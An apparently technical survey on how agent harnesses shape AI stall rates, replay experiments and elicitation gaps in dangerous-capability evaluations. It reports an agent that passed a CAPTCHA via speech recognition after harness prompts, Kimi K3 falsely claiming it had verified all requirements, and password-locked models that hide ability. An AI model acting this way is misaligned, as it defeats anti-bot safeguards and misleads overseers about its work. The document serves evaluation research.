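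Kimi's low score in Pi is partly due to errors at the model's provider, which cut off 25 of its 62 runs on Terminal-Bench 4. All 25 counted as failures. Handling such errors is partly the harness's job, but the comparison might have looked quite different with a more reliable connection.

Kapoor and colleagues found large effects with models from 2025. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on software repair, although the general-purpose harness was usually cheaper. On web tasks, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. Two web agents with nearly equal accuracy differed ninefold in cost, but they used different models, so the harness may account for only part of the difference.

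### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each harness lets the agent do. In the Shandong study, every harness gave the agent a shell, which a capable model can use to read, edit and test files without special tools. The researchers also found no reliable differences when they tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheet and data-analysis tasks, so small gaps aren't limited to software repair. On web tasks, the harness may determine which pages the agent can find and how it sees them, and the agent can't easily make up for a poor tool.

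Reasoning settings may matter too. Starace ran every model with extended reasoning turned off, so a harness that required a plan may have made up for some of the missing reasoning. The Shandong researchers tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with reasoning on and off on their 45 hard tasks. Turning it off lowered the model's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, but the score changed little in Claude Code (up 2 points) and OpenCode (up 3 points). With only two runs per setting, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the gap between harnesses can depend on how much the model reasons.

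Stronger models don't always depend less on the harness. Starace predicted they would, but the prediction failed on the harder questions. Scores near 0% or 100% leave little room for a difference, which helps explain the small gaps for Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and for DeepSeek V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4. The gap can be large again when a strong model faces a hard task. A model's habits also matter, such as whether it sets timeouts or sends incomplete tool calls. In the Freehand tests described earlier, the strongest models gained from a harness that left most decisions to them, while weaker ones did better in their developers' harnesses.

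A tight token budget can create differences between harnesses that disappear under a larger one. Lewis's harness solved far more tasks than the control, but the model had a context window of only 20,480 tokens. The same harness, without further tuning, also helped three other models with that window. Limits on output can have a similar effect. The Shandong researchers took finished runs by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and counted any with more than about 7,900 output tokens as failures. Scores fell from about 83% for all three harnesses to 53.5% for Claude Code, 49.2% for OpenCode and 33.7% for mini-SWE-agent. They didn't rerun the agents under that limit, so the drops reflect how much the model normally writes in each harness, and agents that knew about the limit might have adapted.

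When a study uses few tasks, chance alone can produce a large gap between the best and worst harnesses. If rerunning a harness flips the outcomes of a share $f$ of $n$ tasks, each score has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{f/2n}$ from chance. The best and worst of three equally good harnesses will differ by about 1.7 times that amount on average. With 50 tasks and a flip rate of 13%, the expected gap is 6 points. The gaps of 2 and 8 points that Vats and Golev found are therefore about what three equally good harnesses could produce. Chance can't plausibly explain the 17-task difference between OpenHands and Pi for Claude Opus 5, even allowing for the many comparisons in the study that reported it.

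Large differences in stalling are easier to detect than smaller differences in success. If two harnesses had the same overflow rate, a split as uneven as 11 overflows in 45 runs for one and none for the other would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. The same 45 tasks would usually be too few to detect a 10-point difference in success. An evaluator with a small budget can therefore learn whether a harness changes how runs end, but needs hundreds of tasks, with reruns, to learn whether it changes how many tasks the model solves.

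## Deciding whether a stall belongs to the model or the harness

Running one model in several harnesses shows how much its stall rate depends on the harness, but not whether another model would respond the same way. To find that out, an evaluator has to vary the model too. The smallest useful experiment is to run two models in two harnesses on the same tasks and compare the four stall rates. The evaluator can then replay some stalled runs, changing one harness option at a time, to find out which option matters.

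### Crossing two models with two harnesses

Suppose an evaluator gives each of the four pairs 100 runs and counts the early quits, using one rule for all of them. The results are invented:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 12% | 10% |

Moving from harness 2 to harness 1 adds 30 points to model A's rate and 2 points to model B's. The interaction is the difference between those two changes:

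$$I = (p_{A1} - p_{A2}) - (p_{B1} - p_{B2}) = 30 - 2 = 28 \text{ points}$$

With $n$ runs in each cell, its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{cells}} p(1-p)} = \sqrt{\frac{0.24 + 0.09 + 0.1056 + 0.09}{100}} \approx 7.2 \text{ points}$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 42 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Most of model A's early quits in harness 1 depend on the combination, since model B seldom quits in that harness and model A seldom quits in the other one.

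Other results would have led to different conclusions:

| Pattern | A in 1 | A in 2 | B in 1 | B in 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure model effect | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Pure harness effect | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 0 |
| Both effects, simply adding up | 40% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0 |
| The example | 40% | 10% | 12% | 10% | 28 |

Model A quits in 40% of its harness 1 runs in every row, so an evaluator who tested only that pair couldn't tell these situations apart. Averaging over the harnesses doesn't help either. In the example, the averages are 25% for model A and 11% for model B, and model A's average is far from its rate in either harness.

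The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. If a harness change cuts model A's rate from 40% to 20% and model B's from 10% to 5%, it halves both rates, but the interaction is 15 percentage points. Comparing ratios as well as differences is therefore useful. In the earlier example, harness 1 multiplies model A's odds of quitting by 6 and model B's by 1.2, so its effect differs between the models on either scale.

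Measuring an interaction also takes many runs, because the variance adds up over four cells instead of two. Matching the precision of a two-cell comparison takes about twice as many runs per cell, or four times as many in total. The formula assumes that runs are independent. If the 100 runs are five attempts at each of 20 tasks, the evaluator should compute the interval by resampling whole tasks, which will usually make it wider.

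### One harness change, opposite effects

Harness changes can move models in opposite directions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety questions, first directly and then through three simple harnesses. One of these, map-reduce, has the model split a question into sub-questions, answer each in a separate call, and combine the results into a final answer.

Five of the models answered 500 questions that test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The figures are the percentage of answers that resisted it:

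| Model | Asked directly | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

The interaction between Opus and Llama is 35.6 points, and the formula above gives an interval of roughly 28 to 43. Someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the harness had no effect.

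In the table, the five models' scores span 38 points when the models are asked directly but 16 under map-reduce, where four of the five score between 29.8% and 33.4%. So despite the opposite signs, the harness may be overriding some of the differences between the models rather than bringing out a separate tendency in each.

Part of the effect may also come from the question format, because the questions were multiple choice and the sub-questions usually omitted the answer options. On separate questions about bias and common misconceptions, restoring the options recovered 40–91% of the loss under map-reduce for four models, but none of it for Llama. Gringras didn't repeat this test on the sycophancy questions.

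These numbers measure sycophancy, so they don't show how large such interactions are for quits or loops. The closest evidence for stalls comes from the loop detector in OpenHands, which ended far more of Kimi K3's runs than of any other model's.

### Replaying a stalled run

A crossed design can show that the combination of model and harness matters, but two harnesses usually differ in dozens of ways. To narrow down the cause, an evaluator can return to a point shortly before a stall, change one harness option, and let the agent continue.

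Suppose harness 1 shows the agent how many tokens it has left and harness 2 doesn't. Model A quits early in 40 runs in harness 1, and the evaluator manages to restore 30 of them to their state three steps before the quit. The evaluator continues each restored run ten times with the token counter and ten times without it, also deleting earlier counter readings from the history for the continuations without it. If the agent quits early in 210 of 300 continuations with the counter (70%) and 60 of 300 without it (20%), the counter accounts for about 50 percentage points.

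The evaluator needs the unchanged continuations as a control. All 30 original runs ended in a quit, so without them the evaluator would compare a 20% quit rate with 100% and credit the change with an 80-point reduction. But the evaluator picked these runs because they had quit, and some quit partly by chance. The evaluator should also replay some runs that didn't quit, since a change that helps stalled runs could disrupt runs that were going well.

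Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim about what in its history made an agent fail needs evidence of this kind, or a method of estimation that someone has checked against it. A judge who reads only the finished transcript can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that happened alongside it. They describe four ways to edit the history:

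- Repair the errors in it.
- Keep the text the same but attribute it to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent.
- Replace part of it with neutral text of the same length.
- Insert an error, an outdated value or a summary.

If deleting a 10,000-token log stops an agent from quitting early, the agent could have been quitting because of what the log contained or because of how much of the context window it filled. Replacing the log with 10,000 tokens of neutral text helps distinguish between the two.

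Replay shows only the effect of what the agent sees from the restart onward. If a short timeout has already left a half-built program on the disk, raising the timeout at the restart doesn't remove it, so the evaluator needs fresh runs that use the longer timeout from the beginning. Options that shape a whole run, such as the set of tools, also need fresh runs.

### Choosing the restart point

It may seem natural to have a language model find the first mistake in the transcript and to restart there. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested how much such labels mean. They restarted failed software repairs from many different steps and estimated the agent's chance of success from each one:

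$$V(h_t) = P(\text{success} \mid \text{history } h_t, \text{ remaining budget } B - t)$$

If step 20 was the decisive mistake, $V$ should drop between steps 19 and 20. For the first agent Shen and colleagues studied, four judge models gave 162 labels on 47 failed runs, and $V$ didn't drop at 66% of the labeled steps. A human annotator did somewhat better, but $V$ still didn't drop at 5 of the 10 human labels they checked. Two of the judge models also labeled a "first mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs.

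The same method works for stalls if the evaluator estimates at each step the chance of an early quit or a loop instead of the chance of success. A sudden rise shows which part of the history to edit. If the chance is already high at the first step, the cause is probably the task, the standing instructions or the model's general tendency, and editing later history won't help much. Each curve took an average of 331 continuations, so most evaluators could use the method on only a few runs.

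### Checking that the restored state is right

A replay is misleading if the restored state differs from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a benchmark whose tools fail at random, restored each one several times, and continued with a fixed program in place of a model. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls would fail. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

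Comparing the copies only with one another would therefore have missed the error, and so would comparing final grades, which were the same every time. The test didn't involve a model, so it is unclear how often such errors would change what a real agent does.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs from AppWorld, the simulated apps used in the compaction experiments described earlier. Only 42 passed a strict check that the printed output, database and test results all matched. When they reset the random number generator before every step, 68 passed. Most of the original mismatches were in printed text, such as a login's expiry time, and had no effect on the final database.

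Long runs are more likely to fail such a check. Of the 24 runs with at least 20 steps, only 4 passed before the reset, and 21 passed after it. Stalled runs are often long, so an evaluator who discards every run that doesn't replay exactly may discard many of the stalls.

Even a strict check can miss a difference between two reconstructions. In one case, both had the same printed output and database. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out and tried to save data using an earlier login. Logging out had canceled that login in only one reconstruction, so the save failed there and succeeded in the other. An agent that continued from these two points could meet an error in only one of them, and an evaluator might attribute the difference to the harness option under test.

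Min and colleagues found that agents repeat more calls after compaction. But they rebuilt each state by rerunning the recorded actions, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that nobody measured whether the rebuilt states matched the originals. Min and colleagues rebuilt the states the same way for both conditions, so any errors probably added noise without favoring either one.

### Three views of what a stall rate describes

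Some stalls are clearly artifacts of the harness, such as the endless retry loops that Hou and colleagues found in agent code. But the harness alone can't explain stall rates that differ widely between models in the same harness. In the crossed example, both models run in harness 1, and only one of them quits often.

A single stall rate can't be a disposition of the model. In Vats and Golev's runs, the same model quit early about twice as often in one harness as in another, and there is no reason to treat either rate as the model's true one. The best support for the view that a stall rate reveals a disposition is that models sometimes rank in roughly the same order when conditions vary. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) found this for eight models on four kinds of block-stacking task, although it varied the task and not the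 harness.

The remaining view is that a stall rate belongs to the model and harness as a pair. This fits the data, but a serious objection is that nobody can observe an agent without some program that runs its tools, so everything an agent does belongs to a pair in this sense. If the view meant only this, it would not distinguish stalls from any other behavior, and a developer could use it to blame the harness for any bad result.

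A model's disposition can be a pattern in its behavior across harnesses. Sugar's solubility shows only in a liquid, and sugar dissolves in water but not in oil. We still call solubility a property of sugar because we can predict what sugar will do in each. Similarly, the context anxiety described earlier is a fact about Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though only a certain kind of harness triggers it, because Claude Opus 4.5 showed little of it in the same harness.

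A pattern in quit rates can be attributed to the model only if it predicts results in new harnesses. A list of model A's quit rates in five harnesses describes only those five model-harness pairs. The claim that model A quits when it sees a low token count also predicts a high quit rate in any other harness that shows the count and a low rate in any that hides it. An evaluator can test this with two new harnesses, one of each kind. If the prediction holds, it is fair to attribute the pattern to the model. Until then, it is safer to say only that model A quit in 40% of runs in harness 1.

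### Failures that survived a harness revision

If a stall persists after several attempts to fix the harness, more of the stall seems due to the model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, six days for each, and $3,000 for model calls. The papers' original authors then graded the results and rejected both.

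Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours and never started over with a new approach, although they could have given the problem to a subagent that hadn't seen the failed attempts. Both also spent less than half the money. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

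Kirgis and colleagues had seen many of these failures in pilot runs and tried to prevent them. They increased the model's reasoning effort, read the logs themselves, and had Claude Fable 5 revise the harness using the logs of the failures. The writing and literature reviews improved, but the main failures remained. One new rule barred the agent from writing its paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours.

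This suggests that the model caused much of the problem, though the revision was a weak test and a better one might have done more. Fable 5 gave too much weight to a single example and swapped rules in ways that didn't seem to address the main failures. The 48-hour rule still let the same kind of model that had stopped too early in the pilots decide when to stop exploring. OpenClaw also had a bug that kept crashing the session, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context in each of the 19 resets, although the run with 14 resets failed in much the same way as the run with 5.

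As a further check, they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The agent's paper again lacked a new contribution and adequate experiments, but this agent spent all its money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The harness restarted the agent whenever it stopped early, so it couldn't end the run with most of its money unspent.

The two setups cover only two of the four pairings of model and harness, Opus in OpenClaw and GPT in Codex, so the change in spending could come from the model, the restart loop or both. Running Opus in Codex with the loop, and GPT in OpenClaw without it, would help separate them. The failures that both setups share are better evidence about the models, but they could also come from other things the setups had in common. The instructions were nearly the same, and neither setup let the agent report that it had found no good answer.

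### From stalling to goal pursuit

Some evaluators want to go a step further and infer from a stall that a model pursues its goals only weakly. How much a stall supports this depends on how often strong and weak pursuers would each stall under the same conditions:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{stall} \mid \text{weak pursuer})}{P(\text{stall} \mid \text{strong pursuer})}$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is a weak pursuer by this likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing a stall. Starting from even odds, two harnesses could lead to very different conclusions:

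| Harness | Strong pursuers stall | Weak pursuers stall | Likelihood ratio | Chance of weak pursuit after a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls are common | 60% | 70% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Stalls are rare | 5% | 40% | 8 | 89% |

If almost every model stalls in one harness, perhaps because old errors fill the context or a timeout is too short, a stall there is very weak evidence about the model. If models that pursue goals strongly nearly always continue in another harness, a stall there suggests that the model pursues its goal less strongly.

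Several stalls make a stronger case than one only to the extent that they are independent. Two independent stalls in the second harness would have a combined likelihood ratio of 64, but if the same misleading message triggered both, the second adds almost nothing. Stalls in different harnesses with different apparent causes are much better evidence.

The two rates are hard to estimate because nobody has a set of models known to pursue goals strongly or weakly. An evaluator could create rough stand-ins by prompting. Everitt and colleagues told a model either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, and its performance rose or fell accordingly. If both versions of a model stall about equally often in a harness, stalls in that harness are probably weak evidence about goal pursuit. The stand-ins are rough because a model that follows an instruction not to care may behave differently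 from one that is weakly motivated to begin with.

The same reasoning applies to persistence. If a harness restarts the agent whenever it stops, agents that pursue goals strongly might keep working in 99% of runs, and agents that pursue them weakly in 97%. Seeing an agent continue then raises the odds that it pursues goals strongly by only 2%. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on producing a requested number of valid items. A harness that tracked the remaining work reached 25–50% success in settings where two simpler harnesses completed no tasks. The tracking was useful, but much of the persistence came from the harness.

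Li and colleagues describe a case where forced persistence was also undesirable. During a web task, GPT-6 Astra ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to solve the test. Two harnesses ended the run there, but the third, openJiuwen, twice sent an automatic message telling the model to continue. The model then installed speech recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test, passed it and completed the task. A score based on persistence or success would favor that run, although the model had asked the user for help in all three harnesses, which was arguably the right thing to do.

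They suggest labeling each important step by whether the model took it unprompted, the model took it after a message from the harness, or the harness took it. An evaluator interested in goal pursuit could then count only the unprompted steps as evidence of persistence.

A model that persists without being prompted doesn't always pursue goals well. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested whether models would abandon a goal when a better one became available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each. GPT-5 switched less readily than the human participants and completed slightly fewer goals, averaging 36.7 to their 38.6.

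### Not wanting, not noticing and not being able

A model that stalls even without pressure from the harness may still be trying. It may be unable to do the next step, or it may not realize that anything is wrong. Everitt and colleagues tried to separate motivation from ability by defining goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has:

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

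In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that accurately. If random towers average 15 cm, full use of its ability would give 17 cm and its real towers average 16 cm, then $GD$ is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

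Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, and most built worse towers than they could have. The longer context didn't explain the drop. The models were from early 2025 and ran in a very simple harness, so the scores are out of date, but the method would work for newer agents.

Everitt and colleagues' test doesn't fully separate a lack of motivation from a failure to notice a problem, because a model may not realize that its estimate is too rough. Some of the weaker models also kept measuring because they were stuck repeating the same output, which would look like diligence in a count of measurements. The researchers reported medians for that reason.

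Recent agents often seem to fail to notice problems in their work. Li and colleagues reviewed 45 tasks that Kimi K3 had failed in openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the agent ended with a final report, and each time it said it had verified all the requirements. In three of these, it had seen a discrepancy and explained it away. Asking the agent to check again often didn't help. On a task to build a simulated game console, it spent seven more turns rechecking with the same faulty test and again reported a perfect match.

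An evaluator can test for each explanation by restarting from a point just before the stall:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Not able | give the agent the difficult step as a separate task, with ample budget | it still fails |
| Not noticing | add the missing evidence to the history, such as the result of a failed test, without telling the agent what to do | it resumes useful work |
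| Not wanting | choose a case where the agent can do the step and recognizes that the task is unfinished, and make clear that it may continue | it still stops, in several harnesses |

The evaluator can question the agent in a copy of the conversation, as Zhang and colleagues did, to find out whether it recognizes that the task is unfinished. Their experiment with the broken search tool showed that an agent can recognize a problem and still not act on it.

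"Not wanting" remains the hardest explanation to establish. In one of the tower-building runs, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them, even though measuring again was easy. But developers may also train models to finish quickly and keep their answers short, and a model that learned this would behave the same way because it had a different goal, not because it lacked one. Raising the stated value of an accurate answer would help test this. If the model then measures more, it was weighing effort against reward; otherwise, the early stop looks more like a habit.

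## Estimating how much capability stalls hide

Even if evaluators can't tell why a model stalls, they may still need to know how much the stalls lowered its score. This matters most in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that developers typically use such tests to argue that a model lacks the necessary ability and needs no extra safeguards.

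A success shows that the model can do the task in at least one harness, but a model that fails might still succeed in a better one. Stalls bias scores downward, because quitting early can turn a likely success into a failure and hardly ever does the reverse. More runs make the score more precise but don't remove this bias. As *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out, a pass rate alone doesn't show whether further engineering would let the model solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of work would add.

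Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind want the score to reflect what a model could do with as much fine-tuning, prompting and computing power as a motivated bad actor would use. Otherwise, someone may find a better technique after release and show that the developer released the model without sufficient safeguards.

### Spurious failures, tradeoffs and real failures

The method for estimating this reachable score goes back to the testing guidelines mentioned earlier, which METR, formerly ARC Evals, published in 2024. The evaluator starts with the best available harness and a model that has at least basic training in following instructions and using tools. The evaluator then sorts the remaining failures by how easily further work could fix them:

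| Category | Meaning | Examples related to stalling | Handling in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | one fix works on nearly all tasks | giving up with plenty of budget left; waiting for approval; a wrongly set time limit | fix and rerun, patch the run and continue, or count it as a success |
| Tradeoff | a fix helps here but may hurt on other tasks | dropping an approach too easily; keeping a bad approach too long; checking every step until the budget runs out | treat as spurious, or fix on practice tasks and let remaining failures stand |
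| Real | no obvious fix | forgetting the goal; failing to use information from earlier in the context | try to fix on practice tasks, then let remaining failures stand |

Quitting a task with plenty of budget left is spurious because unused budget has no value, and a general fix, such as showing the agent how much budget remains, should work almost everywhere. Fixing an agent's tendency to drop individual approaches too easily involves a tradeoff, because telling it to spend longer on each one helps when the approach is sound but wastes budget when it isn't.

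Loops can fall into either category. METR counts a habit of choosing the same unhelpful action as spurious, so forty identical edits would qualify, while forty varied steps on a hopeless algorithm would be a tradeoff. To count as spurious, a bad habit should be easy for an attentive person to spot and correct without special knowledge of the task. It should also err in the same direction each time, as when a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are.

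The evaluator does most of the repair work on a development set, a group of practice tasks separate from the test set. Before running the test set, the evaluator deals with every spurious failure and all other major kinds of failure. If new kinds keep appearing, the evaluator still deals with every spurious failure but only the five most important other kinds. Spurious failures on the test set still get the special handling in the table.

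This gives the evaluator a lot of discretion, which a developer who wants a low score could abuse. If excluding or redoing runs lowers the score significantly, METR therefore treats the drop as evidence of gaming. An outside reviewer can also read the transcripts to check that every run counted as a failure has an explanation the rules allow.

METR suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which is a model trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure works, it should recover the model's full ability without the password, so the final score should be the same with and without the lock.

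The scheme is informed guesswork, and METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines. METR also warned that the scheme can give too low a score if a fixable weakness never appears as a specific failure, and too high a score if an evaluator wrongly calls a failure spurious.

### The o1 evaluations

In late August and early September 2024, METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. METR found that they did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.

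The harness was a large part of the difficulty. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that the models planned well and wrote good code in one step, but in basic harnesses they struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. When METR used them as advisers to other agents, they performed as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) mentions that METR originally developed Triframe, its harness with a separate adviser, for o1-preview.

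*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) reports that METR had also tested with far fewer resources than the level described as conservative in METR's own example protocol. METR expected its results for an o1 model to be too low because the agents had limited computing time and METR had limited time to improve the harnesses. A few days of work had already raised o1-preview's performance substantially, and METR had a similar experience with an early version of o1 later that year. A score that is still rising when the evaluator runs out of time can't serve as an upper bound on the model's capability.

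### What METR does now

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 shows how it later approached the same question. The model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR looked for several ways in which that could be a serious underestimate:

- It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then. Gains beyond 5 million were modest.
- It tried Codex and a simple harness with automatic compaction. Both seemed to do worse than its usual harness, though they ran on somewhat different tasks.
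- It read failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent lacked. Removing them raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- It asked OpenAI to confirm that it had shared every technique it knew would drastically improve performance, and that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. METR did not verify the answers independently.

Removing the seven tasks raised the older GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%. The faults therefore hardly affected the comparison between the two models, but they lowered both models' measured horizons, which matters when a developer has promised safeguards for models above a fixed threshold.

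METR could tolerate an error of that size because its conclusion had a much larger margin. Assuming no break in the trend, it projected that OpenAI's models might at worst reach a time horizon of about 13 hours 25 minutes within six months, five times the measured horizon. METR still considered this too low for the dangers it was studying. An elicitation gap of 28% would matter far more for a model just below a threshold.

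*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's standard procedure, which keeps the split between development and test tasks. Evaluators use a small development set to choose a harness and fix spurious failures. They then run each task in a larger test set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards, they check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. The work usually takes at least one to two weeks.

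This procedure is simpler than the one in the 2024 guidelines. METR describes restarting runs when infrastructure or tasks break, but doesn't mention resuming individual runs in which the agent gave up, or counting those runs as successes. If a model starts quitting in a new way on the longer test tasks, those failures would presumably stay in the score.

### Published elicitation gaps

*ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office work in simulated workspaces, reports the most striking gap directly related to early stopping. Six models ran in OpenClaw, first without any guidance on the workspace and then with a general prompt and "skills" (files of instructions). The agents solved 0–8% of the tasks without this guidance and 39–63% with it. Without it, 39–65% of the runs ended within three steps.

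*ClawsBench* calls the low scores an "information floor" rather than a capability floor. That seems right, since the same models did far better once they were given guidance on how to operate in the workspace. Without that guidance, GPT-5.4 still solved 30% of the tasks in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 17% in Claude Code, because those harnesses supply some of their own tool definitions. With the guidance, the differences between harnesses shrank to 6 points or less.

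Short runs can make a model look safe as well as incapable. Without guidance, agents in OpenClaw took unsafe actions in only 0–4% of the safety tests. An agent that stops within three steps has little chance to do anything dangerous. *ClawsBench* found that when agents discovered the tools, they took unsafe actions without hesitation.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports further cases in which a score was too low. One comes from τ-Bench Airline, where an agent handles requests from simulated customers. A task counts under pass^5 only if the agent solves it in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered this measure by nearly 50% for frontier agents. Even small faults can lower this measure a lot, because one spoiled attempt fails the whole task. If a faulty simulated customer spoiled 10% of runs at random,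 a perfect agent would solve only 59% of the tasks in all five attempts.

| Model and date | Fault or missing help | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, 2026 (*ClawsBench*) | no guidance on the workspace | 0–8% solved, against 39–63% with guidance |
| Frontier agents on τ-Bench Airline, 2026 (Kirgis and colleagues) | errors and ambiguities in tasks | pass^5 nearly 50% too low |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 (METR) | seven faulty tasks | horizon of 2h 42m, against 3h 28m without them |
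| Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, 2025 (Kirgis and colleagues) | overly strict grading | score 17% too low |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on METR's HCAST tasks, 2025 (Kirgis and colleagues) | scoring bug | score 16% too low |

In 2024, Glazunov and Brand had already achieved a larger gain, raising scores on a cybersecurity test up to twentyfold by giving models tools and room to reason, among other changes. Shah and colleagues cite this result as a reason for careful elicitation. A score can rise twentyfold only if it starts at 5% or less, so the ratio may reflect a poor original setup as much as a good new one.

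Most of these figures concern faulty tasks, grading or missing information, and none isolates the effect of stalls. Even in *ClawsBench*, the guidance may have helped agents that would have kept working anyway. The closest measurement so far is an estimate, based on the Shandong researchers' data, that context overflows lowered mini-SWE-agent's score by at most 6.7 points on 45 hard tasks. Evaluators who want a figure for another harness will have to measure it themselves.

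### Preventing quits with larger budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, made it nearly impossible for an agent to quit. In their main experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, six models attempted tasks from five benchmarks. After each submission, the harness prompted the agent with the option to refine its answer or try something substantially different. An agent could submit up to 999 times, and compaction let it continue beyond its context window.

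Every task ran under two conditions. In one, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the agent's answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. A separate model stopped any run after three equivalent submissions in a row, so some looping runs were counted as cut-off runs.

The budgets were far above the usual ones:

| Benchmark | Typical tokens per run | Tokens allowed |
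|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million |

Larger budgets improved scores substantially on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and had less effect on others. Allowing repeated submissions helped on every benchmark. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A small fixed budget may therefore underestimate the newest models most.

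METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed when METR raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens. This is compatible with the earlier finding if most of the gain from a larger budget comes before 8 million tokens, at least on METR's software tasks. That budget is already 125 times the typical one for Humanity's Last Exam.

Telling the agent whether each answer is correct makes the estimate harder to interpret. An attacker breaking into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt worked, so this feedback may be realistic for cyberattacks. Someone asking for medical or scientific advice often can't check the answer as easily. The condition without feedback is a better guide to such cases, provided the evaluator grades only the last answer.

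An evaluator can also use this setup to estimate how much stopping early lowers an agent's score, by comparing the agent's first and last submissions in the same run. The first submission shows what the agent would have scored if the run had ended there. If the first submissions solve 45% of the tasks and the last ones solve 50%, forcing the agent to continue added 5 percentage points.

### How much effort is enough

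No budget or harness can settle how much capability stalls hide, because an evaluator can always try something else. Shah and colleagues consider a conservative rule that the evaluator put in more skilled effort than an attacker probably would. They think this would usually be excessive and conclude that the right amount of effort for a dangerous-capability evaluation "remains an open question".

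Developers' own policies also leave room for interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a policy that promises fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and multi-agent setups, with effort scaled to the resources of the relevant attackers. The paper scores this one 75% on this point because the policy doesn't specify the attackers' assumed resources or how much computing power the developer will use for fine-tuning.

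METR aimed for as much work as a small, experienced team could do within a month. A fixed period makes costs predictable, but it can end just as the team finds an important fix. Recording the score after each round of repairs would be useful. If three rounds raise it from 45% to 53%, 57% and 58%, the easy gains are probably running out. If they instead raise it to 48%, 53% and 60%, the final score is a poor guide to what another week would achieve.

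### A worked estimate

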